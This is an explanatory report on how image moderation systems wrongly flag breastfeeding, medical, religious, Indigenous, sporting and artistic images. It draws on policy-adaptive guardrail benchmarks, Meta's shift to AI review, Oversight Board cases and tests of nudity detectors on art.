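*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* includes a policy with the exemption that PolicyShiftGuard lacks. The policy bans pictures of female nipples "except in post-mastectomy, breastfeeding, or medical/educational contexts". Google's Gemini wrote this policy and four others, two stricter and two more permissive. The strictest bans all nudity, even in statues, and any picture of a kiss. The most permissive allows even hateful or shocking pictures unless they involve something like a threat or fraud.

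The test set, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of pictures. Each pair is a harmful picture and a copy in which image-editing software has changed only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled every picture under all five policies. The paper reports results only for each policy as a whole, not separately for breastfeeding or mastectomy pictures, so it doesn't show whether any model applied the exemption for them. Under the policy with that exemption, the best version of SafeGuard-VL had an F1 of 0.36, slightly worse than the 0.37 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without the safety training.

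The most permissive policy gives a clearer measure of over-filtering because it allows every picture in the set, so every block is wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B blocked 53 percent of the pictures, the best version of SafeGuard-VL blocked 46 percent, and QwenGuard-7B, an earlier safety model, blocked 84 percent. These figures show that models block pictures even when the written policy allows them, but they aren't error rates for innocent photographs, since many pictures in the set would look harmful to most people.

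Models also did badly when the rules became stricter. The strictest policy forbids 59 percent of the pictures, so a model that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.74, higher than the 0.66 that SafeGuard-VL's best version scored.

Training on a single policy can make a detector worse at applying written rules. When the researchers trained a model on the right answers for the most permissive policy, it stopped using the rules and called every picture safe under all five policies. This is probably why PolicyShiftGuard's paired examples helped so much. PolicyShiftGuard-7B averaged 0.62 on SafeEditBench, against 0.46 for the version of SafeGuard-VL that Song and colleagues tested.

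### When a trained classifier is still better

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading models. The warning concerned text. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, can't process images, unlike the monitor for OpenAI's image generator. Even on text, when the larger model received several policies at once, it applied all of them correctly to only 46 percent of items, compared with 43 percent for GPT-5, a much larger general model.

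The evidence for images is mixed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* compares F1 scores for sexual pictures in UnsafeBench. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, which uses a fixed list of concepts, scored 0.79, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.36. But a version of SafeGuard-VL that had also learned to describe harmful pictures scored 0.89. A vision-language model can therefore beat an older detector at the task that detector was built for, though it may need a lot of training.

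Policy-reading models are also slow and expensive to run on everything people post, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its internal policy-reading model examines. That model can clear a picture that the classifiers wrongly flagged, but the harmful pictures they missed never reach it.

Suppose a fast detector correctly flags 950 of 1,000 harmful pictures and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones, as in the earlier example of a million uploads. If PolicyShiftGuard then checked the flagged pictures with the same error rates it had on unfamiliar policies, the wrong blocks would fall to about 2,100, but the harmful pictures caught would also fall, to about 580. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it does when setting a threshold.

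### Meta's change in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside companies for content review and use more advanced AI systems instead. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. Meta doesn't explain whether they read the written rules with each post, as PolicyShiftGuard does, or learned them in training. The rules stayed the same, and people still make some decisions, such as the final decision when someone appeals a disabled account. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of the review work by June.

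Meta compares its new systems with its most experienced reviewers before it lets the systems act, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Meta says that in an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the systems found twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. By November, it was reporting that they found 10 percent more violations than human reviewers and made 13 percent fewer mistakes on average.

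Employees gave the Guardian a very different account that month, Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that the rules permit. They also said mistakes had become harder to get corrected, because some teams had shrunk by half and others no longer existed. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional. It also denies insiders' suggestion, reported in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, that it made the change to save money.

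The two accounts of how well the systems work could both be true. As an invented example, suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10 percent of posts, whether or not an exemption applies, and AI makes mistakes on 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent fewer. If 5 percent of posts depend on an exemption and the AI gets 30 percent of those wrong, it can reach that average with an error rate of 7.6 percent on the rest. Mistakes on breastfeeding, medical and similar pictures would then have tripled while the overall error rate fell. The employees gave no actual counts. Meta could settle the question by publishing error rates for the posts its exemptions are meant to protect, but the results it has released are averages or cover other problems, such as scams and solicitation.

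## Breastfeeding, pregnancy and medical images

Because Meta has not provided error rates, outsiders have had to test commercial detectors, appeal individual removals and survey health organisations. Their evidence leaves little doubt that detectors and platforms misjudge breastfeeding, pregnancy and medical images, but it gives almost no indication of how often.

### The Guardian's tests of three detectors

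In February 2023 The Guardian and the Pulitzer Center published an investigation in which two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through detectors sold by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The photographs showed people in underwear or exercising, and medical tests that involved some nudity. The journalists compared the scores for similar pictures of women and men. At least part of the testing took place in 2021, and Amazon has replaced its labels since then, so the results don't show what the three services would do today.

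A photograph from the US National Cancer Institute showed how to examine a breast for signs of cancer. Google's classifier gave it the highest rating for "racy" content, Microsoft's gave it an 82 percent confidence score for explicitly sexual content, and Amazon's labeled it as explicit nudity.

Microsoft's detector was wrong by any ordinary definition, since a demonstration of a medical examination isn't explicitly sexual. Google's was also wrong if "racy" means suggestive. Amazon's may have applied its label correctly, because a bare breast in a clinic is still nudity. More training could correct the first two results but not Amazon's, where the problem is more likely that the label covers both medical and sexual nudity.

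Google's detector also rated a photograph of a pregnant belly "very likely" to be racy, and Microsoft's rated it sexually suggestive with 90 percent confidence. Microsoft's detector gave a picture of two women in underwear a racy score of 96 percent. A customer who wanted to hide underwear but allow pregnancy could have set a threshold between those two scores, but that would not have fixed the main problem, since the next pregnancy photograph might have scored 97.

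Microsoft investigated after the journalists contacted it. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said the initial results didn't suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. Neither the Guardian's article nor Microsoft's reply includes overall rates for women and men, so their findings are hard to compare. They may not conflict, because if Microsoft accepted "racy" as the right label for a woman in a bra, it would not have counted the scores that troubled the journalists as false positives.

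Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that straight men had labelled most of the training pictures. The DIVE ratings give this guess little support, since women in that study were slightly more likely than men to find a picture harmful.

### Eight views against 655

The Guardian also looked for signs that scores like these affect what people see. In May 2021 Gianluca Mauro, a co-author of the article, published a LinkedIn post with a picture of two women in tube tops. It got 29 views in an hour, compared with the roughly 1,000 Mauro was used to. Mauro then posted the same text with a different picture and got 849.

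A second test compared a photograph of two women in underwear with one of two men in underwear. Microsoft's detector scored the women's picture at 96 percent for raciness and the men's at 14 percent. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the women's picture got 8 views in an hour and the men's got 655.

These are big differences, but they come from only two pairs of posts. Feeds tend to show a post more widely once people react to it, so a small difference in early reactions can become a large difference in views. Twenty pairs posted in random order would have been a much better test. LinkedIn said only that it combines automated techniques, human review and members' reports, and didn't confirm that it uses Microsoft's detector. If LinkedIn did rely on those scores, the detector was at fault, because it scored two pictures of people in underwear so differently that any threshold between 14 and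 96 percent would have separated them.

*Undress or fail*, an older AlgorithmWatch test of Instagram, reports the opposite pattern. Posts with women in underwear or bikinis were 54 percent more likely to appear in volunteers' feeds, and posts with bare-chested men were 28 percent more likely. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60 percent less likely to appear. Both patterns could occur on one platform. A feed that favours whatever people linger on might promote bikini pictures, while a detector hides those that cross its threshold. One of two very similar photographs could then be promoted and the other hidden.

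### What Meta's rule allows

Unlike the label lists of commercial detectors, Meta's written rules mention breastfeeding. An early version of Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* banned uncovered female nipples but exempted breastfeeding, childbirth, health and protest, with no exemption for genitals. Saliou (2022) reports in *Meta allows more nudity in a medical context* that Meta added an exemption for genitals in medical and health posts in June 2022, and that Facebook had repeatedly removed breast cancer campaigns in the years before.

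The version in force in October 2026 sorts these pictures into narrower categories. The last row of the table comes from the separate rules for advertisers, which are also called *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*.

| What the picture shows | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Female nipple, breastfeeding | Allowed |
| Female nipple, act of protest | Allowed |
| Female nipple, medical or health context, including mastectomy | Allowed with a label saying it may be sensitive |
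| Genitals, childbirth or self-examination for cancer | Allowed with the same label |
| Female nipple or genitals, gender confirmation surgery | Adults only, with the label |
| Female nipple in an advertisement about health or breastfeeding | Adults only |

Breastfeeding has fewer conditions than any of the health contexts, but its boundary is still vague. Meta's introduction to the rule refers to women "actively engaged in breast-feeding", while the rule requires only a breastfeeding "context". A photograph taken just after the baby has let go fits the rule's wording but perhaps not the introduction's.

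In its January 2023 ruling on the bare-chested couple, the Oversight Board called the exemptions "extensive and confusing", the Miami Herald reports. Each exemption also adds another context that the detector has to recognise. Childbirth, protest and recovery from surgery look very different, and learning to recognise a nursing baby doesn't teach a detector to recognise mastectomy scars.

Bec Wood, who photographs breastfeeding and pregnancy in Perth, Australia, told The Guardian that Instagram had removed some of her pictures and kept others off its Explore page, where people find accounts they don't follow. The rule exempts breastfeeding, but Wood no longer trusted Instagram to apply it. She began covering nipples in her pictures because she gets all her work through Instagram and losing her account would have bankrupted her. The three commercial detectors rated some of her photographs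 as racy, nude or explicitly sexual. Instagram may use a quite different system, so those ratings don't explain why it restricted her pictures.

### A breast cancer post in Brazil

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for Pink October, a campaign to raise awareness of breast cancer. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, with descriptions underneath such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed a woman's nipple. A classifier trained to find nudity in photographs detected and removed the post without human involvement, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*.

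Facebook's standard, which also applied to Instagram, already allowed the post because it permitted nipples in the context of "breast cancer awareness". But the removal notice cited only Instagram's shorter guidelines, which mentioned breastfeeding and mastectomy scars and left out cancer awareness. The user appealed. Facebook, as Meta was then called, restored the post in December, after the Board had chosen the case and long after the campaign had ended. The company then argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board disagreed and ruled against it in January 2021. The Board added that because the rule treats male and female nipples differently, inaccurate automation mostly silences women.

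The detector was at fault, but the Oversight Board and Meta disagreed about how. The Board said the software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese. Meta denies this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It says its models take account of text on images but can't rely on it alone, because some people write "breast cancer" on prohibited pictures to get them past the filter. Meta blames the error on a shortage of examples, since posts about breast cancer are very rare compared with nudity that breaks the rules.

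An invented example shows why this shortage matters. Suppose 100,000 posts show a bare breast. Of these, 200 are about cancer awareness and the other 99,800 break the rules, including 100 whose makers added the words "breast cancer" as a disguise. A detector that removes everything is right 99.8 percent of the time, so training does little to teach it the exception. If the detector also reads the text, it can pick out the 300 posts that mention breast cancer, but a third of those are pornography. Removing all 300 would block every awareness post, and allowing them all would let the disguise work. The obvious answer is to send them to human reviewers, since 300 posts is not many to review.

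Meta improved the way Instagram recognises breast cancer in text and added a classifier for health content. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in 30 days of early 2023 the text improvements helped send 2,500 posts to human review that the old system would have removed. Meta told the Oversight Board that the figure was 1,000 for a four-week period that began shortly before the first one ended. Neither figure shows how many posts the reviewers then allowed.

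The Board had asked for much more than better text recognition:

| Request | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Recognise text on images better | Changed Instagram's systems in July 2021 |
| Name breast cancer awareness in Instagram's guidelines | Did so |
| Tell users when automation made the decision | Said in February 2021 that it would test this |
| Let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person | Declined |
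| Audit a representative sample of automated removals | Said it already did this, but published nothing to show it |
| Publish the number of automated removals and the share later reversed | Said in February 2021 that it needed more time |

EU law now requires Meta to publish appeal figures, which partly meet the last request but put all adult nudity in one category. The audit would be more useful, but its design would have to account for how rare the exemptions are. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 removals would contain about two awareness posts, far too few to estimate an error rate. Meta would need a separate sample of removed posts that mention cancer, breastfeeding or surgery.

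### Removals after the fix

Mistakes continued after the changes. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 posts by users in 11 countries that Meta removed in October and November 2024. Six had illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars with nipple tattoos, and four told the stories of people who had had breast cancer. Meta restored all 15 after the Board asked about them.

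The fifteen posts can't give an error rate because the Board chose cases in which Meta had admitted a mistake. Users normally have to exhaust Meta's appeal process before they can go to the Board, so Meta had probably considered each post at least twice. Meta says that people review most nudity appeals. If people reviewed these appeals, they repeated the software's mistakes, and a better detector would have solved only part of the problem. If software reviewed them, that strengthens the Board's case for human review.

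In two other cases, Meta removed posts about cancer self-checks years after they were shared, and the Oversight Board never learned why it acted after so long. In April 2014 a woman in Spain shared an animated video on how to check one's breasts for cancer. Fewer than 500 people had seen it when Meta removed it more than nine years later, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam*. The Board's *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics* describes drawings that a cancer survivor in the UK posted in 2019 and Meta removed five years later. Meta restored both posts.

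The rule probably wasn't the cause, because the pictures hadn't changed and Meta had widened its health exemption in the meantime. A new detector or a lower threshold could have flagged the old posts during a fresh scan, or another user could have reported them. The woman in Spain said that nothing would have happened to pictures of male breasts. She was probably right, but the second case shows that men's health posts can also be flagged when they show genitals.

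Breast cancer charities were still complaining in late 2026. In its open letter *ADD YOUR NAME*, the UK charity Breast Cancer Now says Meta deleted some of its posts that October and hid others behind a "sensitive content" screen, but it doesn't say how many. The charity says this matters because around two-thirds of breast cancers are found because people check themselves.

The two parts of this complaint have different causes. Deleting an illustration of breast cancer symptoms breaks Meta's own rule, so a detector or a reviewer must have made a mistake. The warning screen follows from the present rule, which puts a label on any female nipple in a health context. The charity says it isn't asking Meta to ignore its policy, but it also asks Meta to stop marking educational nudity as sensitive. Meta would have to rewrite the rule to do that, because better detection would still leave the label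 in place.

### A photograph for the doctor

Kashmir Hill reported the best-known case of a wrongly flagged medical picture in The New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021, a nurse asked a San Francisco family for photographs of their toddler's swollen genitals before a video consultation. The father, whom the newspaper called Mark, took them on his phone, which copied them to Google's servers. Software there flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google closed his account two days after he took the pictures, and the police investigated him. They decided that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

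Since the photographs were new, a classifier must have flagged them. The flag was understandable, because a close-up of a child's genitals is the kind of picture such a classifier is built to find, and nothing in the image shows that a nurse asked for it. A threshold high enough to clear the photographs might also have let images of real abuse through.

Google's worse failures came after the detector flagged the pictures. Its human reviewers judged them without the medical history, and when the police later supplied the missing context, Google didn't act on it. A parent in this position needs an appeal in which a doctor's note counts as evidence, and no change to the detector can provide that.

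### Surveys of health organisations

Most published figures on removed health posts come from campaign groups' surveys of people who chose to answer. Thomas (2025) reports that the Center for Intimacy Justice, a US group, surveyed 159 nonprofits, businesses, creators and sex educators, and 63 percent said Meta had removed their content. According to Context's *Google, Meta, others accused of blocking health content*, more than half had lost content on TikTok, and Google had rejected advertisements from nearly 70 percent.

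CensHERship, a British campaign against the censorship of women's health content, has published even higher figures. Femtech World's *Women’s health content censored and blocked on social media* says that nine in ten of the 54 organisations and creators in one of the campaign's surveys reported some form of censorship within a year. In CensHERship's 2025 white paper, 90 percent of those polled reported suppression on Instagram and 52 percent on Facebook, and 53 percent said they now censor themselves, according to DIGIT. *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?* (김, 2026), drawing on a BBC story, reports that by October 2026 the campaign had surveyed nearly 200 people and organisations, 96 percent of whom had experienced a restriction.

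People with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a survey, but even a perfect sample wouldn't turn 96 percent into an error rate. The surveys count organisations that have ever had trouble, not the share of their posts that a platform restricted. If a platform wrongly restricts a share $e$ of health posts, and an organisation publishes $n$ of them, the chance that it runs into at least one mistake is

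$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

when mistakes are independent. With an error rate of 1 percent and 300 posts, this comes to 95 percent. The survey result is therefore compatible with a platform that handles 99 out of 100 health posts correctly. It is equally compatible with one that does far worse. CensHERship's finding that 38 percent of respondents had at least ten incidents in a year, which DIGIT also reports, is a little more informative, since rare mistakes would seldom hit a small account ten times.

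The surveys also mix pictures with words and advertisements. In 김's article, the owner of a business that sells body pillows for pregnant women said that Meta removed an advertisement because it contained the word "pregnancy", and that it took ten months of talks to lift the restriction. If the explanation she got was right, an image detector was not involved. In another case in the article, Eve Appeal, a charity for gynaecological cancers, said Instagram had removed a drawing of the vulva that it had posted to explain vulval cancer. Meta's current rule allows such a drawing with a label, so the rule wasn't the cause. Meta didn't comment on the case, but said that it permits women's health content and was consulting health groups on improvements.

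Better figures may have to come from regulators. The organisations CensHERship and The Case For Her filed complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act in March 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Stop censoring our bodies* (2025). The European Commission can demand internal data from the largest platforms, including how many health posts they removed and how many of those removals were wrong.

### Breastfeeding pictures that passed

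While health charities were losing posts, a Facebook page called Mom Daily was publishing AI-generated pictures of women breastfeeding babies, many of them deformed. 404 Media's *Horrific AI-Generated Breastfeeding Images Bypass Facebook’s Moderation* reported in January 2025 that the page had more than 77,000 followers and had posted hundreds of AI-generated images in two years. Users had shared the breastfeeding pictures hundreds of times.

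These pictures may have got past Meta's detectors because its rules allow them, rather than because the detectors made a mistake. Meta's nudity rule treats AI-generated images like photographs, and its exemption for breastfeeding doesn't require the mother to be real, so a detector that correctly recognised breastfeeding would have let many of them through. If so, removing such pages would require a different rule, perhaps one against spam or deceptive AI images.

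Meta could limit the exemption to real photographs. It would then need a second detector to tell real photographs from generated ones, and whenever that detector misclassified a real photograph as generated, Meta would remove a nursing mother's post.

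## Sport, religion, customary dress and art

Meta's nudity rule has an exemption for breastfeeding but none for the customary dress of Indigenous women, and it treats an oil painting of a nude more leniently than a photograph of one. Sport and religion raise other problems, such as wrestling holds that look like sex or assault, and the swastika, a sacred symbol that the Nazis also used. Wrongful flags have been measured well only for art. The best evidence for customary dress is four cases before the Oversight Board, and the evidence for sport and religion is weaker still.

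### Sport

Swimmers and gymnasts show a lot of skin or wear tight clothing, sumo wrestlers are nearly naked, and fighters grip or hit each other. Riccio, Curto and colleagues note in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* that older detectors that measured skin could mistake pictures of people in bikinis for pornography, especially people with larger bodies. A larger swimmer fills more of the frame with skin than a smaller one in the same pose and at the same distance.

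None of the audits described so far gives a separate false positive rate for swimmers, gymnasts or wrestlers. ImageNet's high-scoring swimsuit classes cannot provide one because they group pictures by clothing, and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) counts 24 covertly taken beach photographs in the two-piece class alone.

The audit by Leu and colleagues allows a rough upper limit on how often detectors wrongly flag sports pictures of men. They tested 7,069 GCC pictures of men, and about 27 percent of the men in that collection were playing sport, which suggests around 1,900 sports pictures. LAION's detector flagged about 47 pictures of men, so even if all 47 showed sport, it wrongly flagged at most about 2.5 percent of the men's sports pictures. The same limit is 0.8 percent for NSFW-CNN and 15 percent for the Stable Diffusion checker. The calculation gives no useful limit for women, because LAION's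 detector flagged about 748 pictures of women, more than the roughly 200 that would have shown sport. Swimmers and sumo wrestlers wear less than most athletes, so the rates for those two sports could be far higher than the average.

Combat sports can also look like violence. The violence label in *SafeVision* (2025) includes "physical fights or assaults", and a boxing match is a physical fight. Song and colleagues record combat sport as a separate attribute, so an operator can write a rule that blocks a street fight and allows a boxing match.

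### Religious symbols and scenes

Hindus, Buddhists and Jains used the swastika as a sign of good fortune long before the Nazis adopted it. The Nazi version usually stands on one corner, while a Hindu one usually sits flat on one side and often has four dots. These differences help tell them apart, but a tilted camera can hide the difference in angle, and many religious swastikas have no dots.

*SafeVision* lists the swastika and the Celtic cross as examples of hateful imagery, though Celtic crosses also stand in churchyards across Ireland. Its definition covers images that express or promote hate, so a swastika carved on a temple shouldn't count. A detector trained mostly on Nazi swastikas could still learn to flag the shape regardless of what it expresses. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) described counting hateful symbols in image collections as "not yet possible by automated methods" and warned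 that whether an image is offensive often depends on the culture.

The most detailed account of how a platform handles such symbols is the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, published in June 2025. One of its three cases concerned the Kolovrat, a type of swastika. Neo-Nazis use it, but so do some pagans "without apparent extremist intent", according to Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025). Meta sorts symbols linked to hateful groups and ideologies into three lists:

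| List | Usual treatment | If there is no caption or other context |
|---|---|---|
| A few notorious symbols | Ordinary reviewers treat them as violations | Meta removes the post, and adds a strike to the account if the symbol is the main subject |
| Many symbols used mostly by hateful groups, including the Kolovrat | Ordinary reviewers treat them as violations unless the context, such as political discussion, excuses them | Meta removes the post without a strike |
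| A few symbols that are also common in harmless settings, including the Odal rune | Specialists look for signs of a hateful meaning | Meta removes the post without a strike |

The ruling doesn't cover Hindu, Buddhist or Jain swastikas, so it doesn't show which list, if any, they are on. If Meta put them on the same list as the Kolovrat, it would remove an uncaptioned photograph of a temple door decorated with one. Many people post holiday pictures without captions, so how Meta treats uncaptioned pictures by default matters a great deal.

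People disagree about these symbols even when they have the context. The Kolovrat post showed a woman with the words "Slavic Army" across her scarf, and its caption expressed pride in being Slavic. Most of the Board thought the post glorified white nationalism. A minority saw no automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism, and would have left it up.

None of this shows how often Meta wrongly removes religious symbols. The Oversight Board found that Meta doesn't collect detailed enough data, and asked it to build a system that detects sudden rises in wrongful removals involving a listed symbol. Such a system might detect it if Meta began removing Diwali decorations every autumn, but would be less likely to detect a few wrongly removed wedding invitations every day.

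Crucifixion scenes and rituals that draw blood resemble violence. The violence label in *SafeVision* includes torture and injuries, and a crucifixion has both. The attributes that Song and colleagues describe for violence include news, medical education and combat sport, but not worship. A rule built from them could allow a news photograph of a man whipping himself in a Good Friday procession, but block the same photograph on a parish website. These points are inferred from written definitions, and no audit described so far has tested detectors on such pictures. Detectors may do better than their definitions suggest, especially with famous paintings.

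### The customary dress of Indigenous women

In some Indigenous cultures women customarily go bare-chested, and to a nudity detector their breasts look like any others. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, also from June 2025, covers four posts on Facebook and Instagram:

| Post | How Meta found it | Meta's final decision | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor's photograph of two Himba women in Namibia | A nudity classifier removed it | Remove | Restore |
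| A video of a Himba dance | A nudity classifier flagged it twice, then a reviewer removed it | Remove | Restore |
| A Brazilian political party's picture of Yanomami women, about illegal mining on their land | A user reported it and a violence classifier flagged it, then a reviewer removed it for nudity | Restore as newsworthy | Leave up |
| A German newspaper's picture of a bare-chested woman, with an article about Maya parenting | A user reported it | Leave up | Remove |

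All four posts broke Meta's ban on visible female nipples as written, so the nudity classifier classified the two Himba posts correctly. Only the violence flag looks like a detector's mistake, and the ruling doesn't explain it. Yanomami people often wear red body paint, which a classifier might mistake for blood, but this explanation is a guess.

Meta allows some Indigenous nudity under unpublished internal guidelines. Only its specialist teams can apply them, and ordinary reviewers have no instructions to send posts to those teams. Both posts that Meta left up came from accounts in its cross-check programme, which gives some accounts extra review. The Brazilian party also had a personal contact at the company. The two people who posted the Himba images had neither advantage.

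The Oversight Board asked Meta to make its exception public. Meta replied that its current technology would make any new nudity exception difficult to enforce. The Board reasonably pointed out that Meta already exempts acts of protest, which are no easier to recognise. But the Board also wanted only specialists to apply the new exception. A classifier could therefore keep removing Himba photographs, which would be restored only if somebody passed them to those specialists. To help identify such photographs, the Board suggested that ordinary reviewers look for hashtags, location tags, body paint, jewellery and ceremonial objects.

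In August 2025 Meta said it was "assessing feasibility" of an exception to its nudity ban, according to its *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025). The public rule in force in October 2026 still had no such exception. The Oversight Board noted that the ban also affects ceremonies such as the Reed Dance in Eswatini, where some women are bare-chested.

Four selected cases can't show how often errors occur. But Meta told the Board that its teams regularly receive questions about cultural nudity, so these cases aren't isolated.

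### Three detectors tested on art

Nude art and pornography both show naked bodies, so a detector has to distinguish them by other features, such as brushwork, pose or lighting. Riccio and colleagues tested how well three open detectors do this: NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2, and Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble released.

The researchers ran each detector on three collections. Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against the censorship of artists, supplied 143 contemporary works that online platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. The works were by nearly 80 artists, and 67 percent were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The second collection had 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, and the third had 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They treated all the art as safe, so every flag on it counted as a false positive.

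| Share flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed 28 percent of the pornography, so it seems to flag nudity less often in general.

The first row overstates the problem for contemporary art as a whole. A platform had already removed every work in that collection, so these works probably look more like pornography than most art does. Some removals may also have followed the platform's rules. Meta now exempts "real-world art" such as paintings and sculptures, which adults can see behind a warning label. The exemption doesn't cover nude photographs, however artistic, or nudes painted on a tablet. A detector that enforces this rule has to tell a photograph of an oil painting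 from a digital painting in the same style, which may be impossible from a small image.

Riccio and colleagues also compared female and male nudes from different periods in the WikiArt collection. Each cell gives the false positive rate for female nudes, then for male nudes.

| Period | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 10.3% / 8.0% | 50.8% / 42.0% | 9.7% / 7.3% |
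| 1800–1850 | 13.4% / 9.8% | 45.5% / 55.7% | 6.2% / 3.3% |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8% / 8.4% | 38.9% / 44.3% | 9.7% / 6.1% |
| 1900–1950 | 7.8% / 3.5% | 36.9% / 34.0% | 8.1% / 2.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9% / 4.2% | 29.8% / 31.0% | 5.6% / 5.6% |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9% / 1.0% | 20.6% / 17.9% | 5.6% / 2.1% |
| All periods | 8.3% / 5.5% | 35.0% / 35.7% | 7.7% / 4.5% |

NudeNet flagged female nudes 1.5 times as often as male ones, and Private Detector 1.7 times. OpenNSFW2 had almost no overall gap and flagged male nudes more often in three of the six periods. These ratios are much smaller than those for LAION's detector or NSFW-CNN on everyday photographs. The difference may be because both sexes are undressed here, but it could also be because the detectors are different.

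The highest rates are for art made before 1900. One likely reason is that this art is more realistic, since many twentieth-century painters distorted or simplified the body. This would also fit the high rates for the censored collection, which is mostly photographs and photorealistic drawings. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They mention another possible reason, which is that the detectors' training data may have included some of the famous WikiArt pictures.

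The three detectors often disagreed. Of the 143 censored works, all three flagged 5 and none flagged 55, so whether the other 83 were flagged depended on the detector. In the WikiArt collection, all three flagged 81 pictures and disagreed about 1,171. If an operator blocked only the pictures that all three flagged, the false positive rate would fall to 3.5 percent on the censored art and 2.6 percent on WikiArt. But this filter would miss at least 28 percent of the pornography, because it would miss everything that Private Detector misses.

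Of the 81 WikiArt pictures that all three detectors flagged, 11 were by the Russian painter Zinaida Serebriakova and 3 were by Amedeo Modigliani, although the collection has a similar number of nudes by each (53 and 54). Riccio and colleagues take this as evidence that some styles are more likely to be flagged. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two painters' subjects and poses also differ, so style may not fully explain it.

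### Retraining the detectors on art

An obvious remedy is to train the detectors on more art. Riccio and colleagues set aside all 143 censored works, 145 WikiArt nudes and 145 pornographic pictures for testing, then trained the detectors further on the remaining WikiArt and Reddit pictures. For NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, they adjusted only the network's last layer.

All three detectors then classified more than 95 percent of the WikiArt and pornographic test pictures correctly, but they did poorly on the censored works. On those, NudeNet's false positive rate rose from 35 to 36 percent and Private Detector's from 22 to 42 percent, while OpenNSFW2's fell from 48 to 42 percent.

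The researchers conclude that visual information may not be enough to separate this art from pornography. A simpler explanation is the mix of training pictures. Most of the art in WikiArt is painted or drawn, while the Reddit pictures are presumably almost all photographs, so a detector could do well by treating paintings as safe and photographs as pornography. That rule would fail on a collection in which most works are photographs or look like them. Finding out whether retraining can work would require training on thousands of contemporary art photographs, but this collection of 143 works was the largest set of censored art the researchers knew of.

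They also tested CLIP, using five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and classified each picture by which phrases it was closer to. With all ten phrases, CLIP wrongly flagged 15 percent of the censored art and 2 percent of the WikiArt nudes, and caught 83 percent of the pornography. CLIP did better than Private Detector, as released, on all three collections. Compared with NudeNet, it flagged much less art but missed four times as much pornography.

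Riccio and colleagues call this method multi-modal because it combines images with text. But the ten phrases are the same for every picture, and CLIP isn't given the artwork's title or caption. Its decision therefore depends only on the pixels, which weakens the case that pixels aren't enough. The pornography it missed mostly showed women in elegant poses and lighting, so skilfully photographed pornography might get past it.

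### Context outside the picture

Some mistakes are unavoidable for a detector that sees only pixels. Most of the Oversight Board objected to the German newspaper's picture because the woman appeared to be Karo, from Ethiopia, while the article was about Maya people in Mexico, who have no tradition of nudity. With an article about Karo customs, the same photograph might have been acceptable. A detector that never sees the article must give both posts the same answer. If a share $q$ of the posts with a particular picture break the rules, its error rate on those posts is at least

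$$\min(q,\; 1-q)$$

If 30 percent of the posts with the Karo photograph misused it, even the best possible detector that sees only the image would be wrong about 30 percent of them. Using captions, places and dates as well can reduce this error rate, but training on more pictures can't.

But the uploader usually supplies this information. One of the posts in the symbols ruling advertised prints of an Odal rune wrapped around a sword. The Digital Rights Foundation points out in *New Cases Involve Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that the caption described the rune's early history but left out its use by Nazis and neo-Nazis. Meta and the Board both allowed the post because nothing in it referred to a hateful ideology. They may have been right, but a neo-Nazi who wanted to sell such prints could use the same caption. Cohen Montemayor makes a similar argument for the campaign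 group CyberWell in *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13 Regarding New Cases Involving Symbols* (2025), using the example of people who incite violence against Jews and Israelis with an inverted red triangle.

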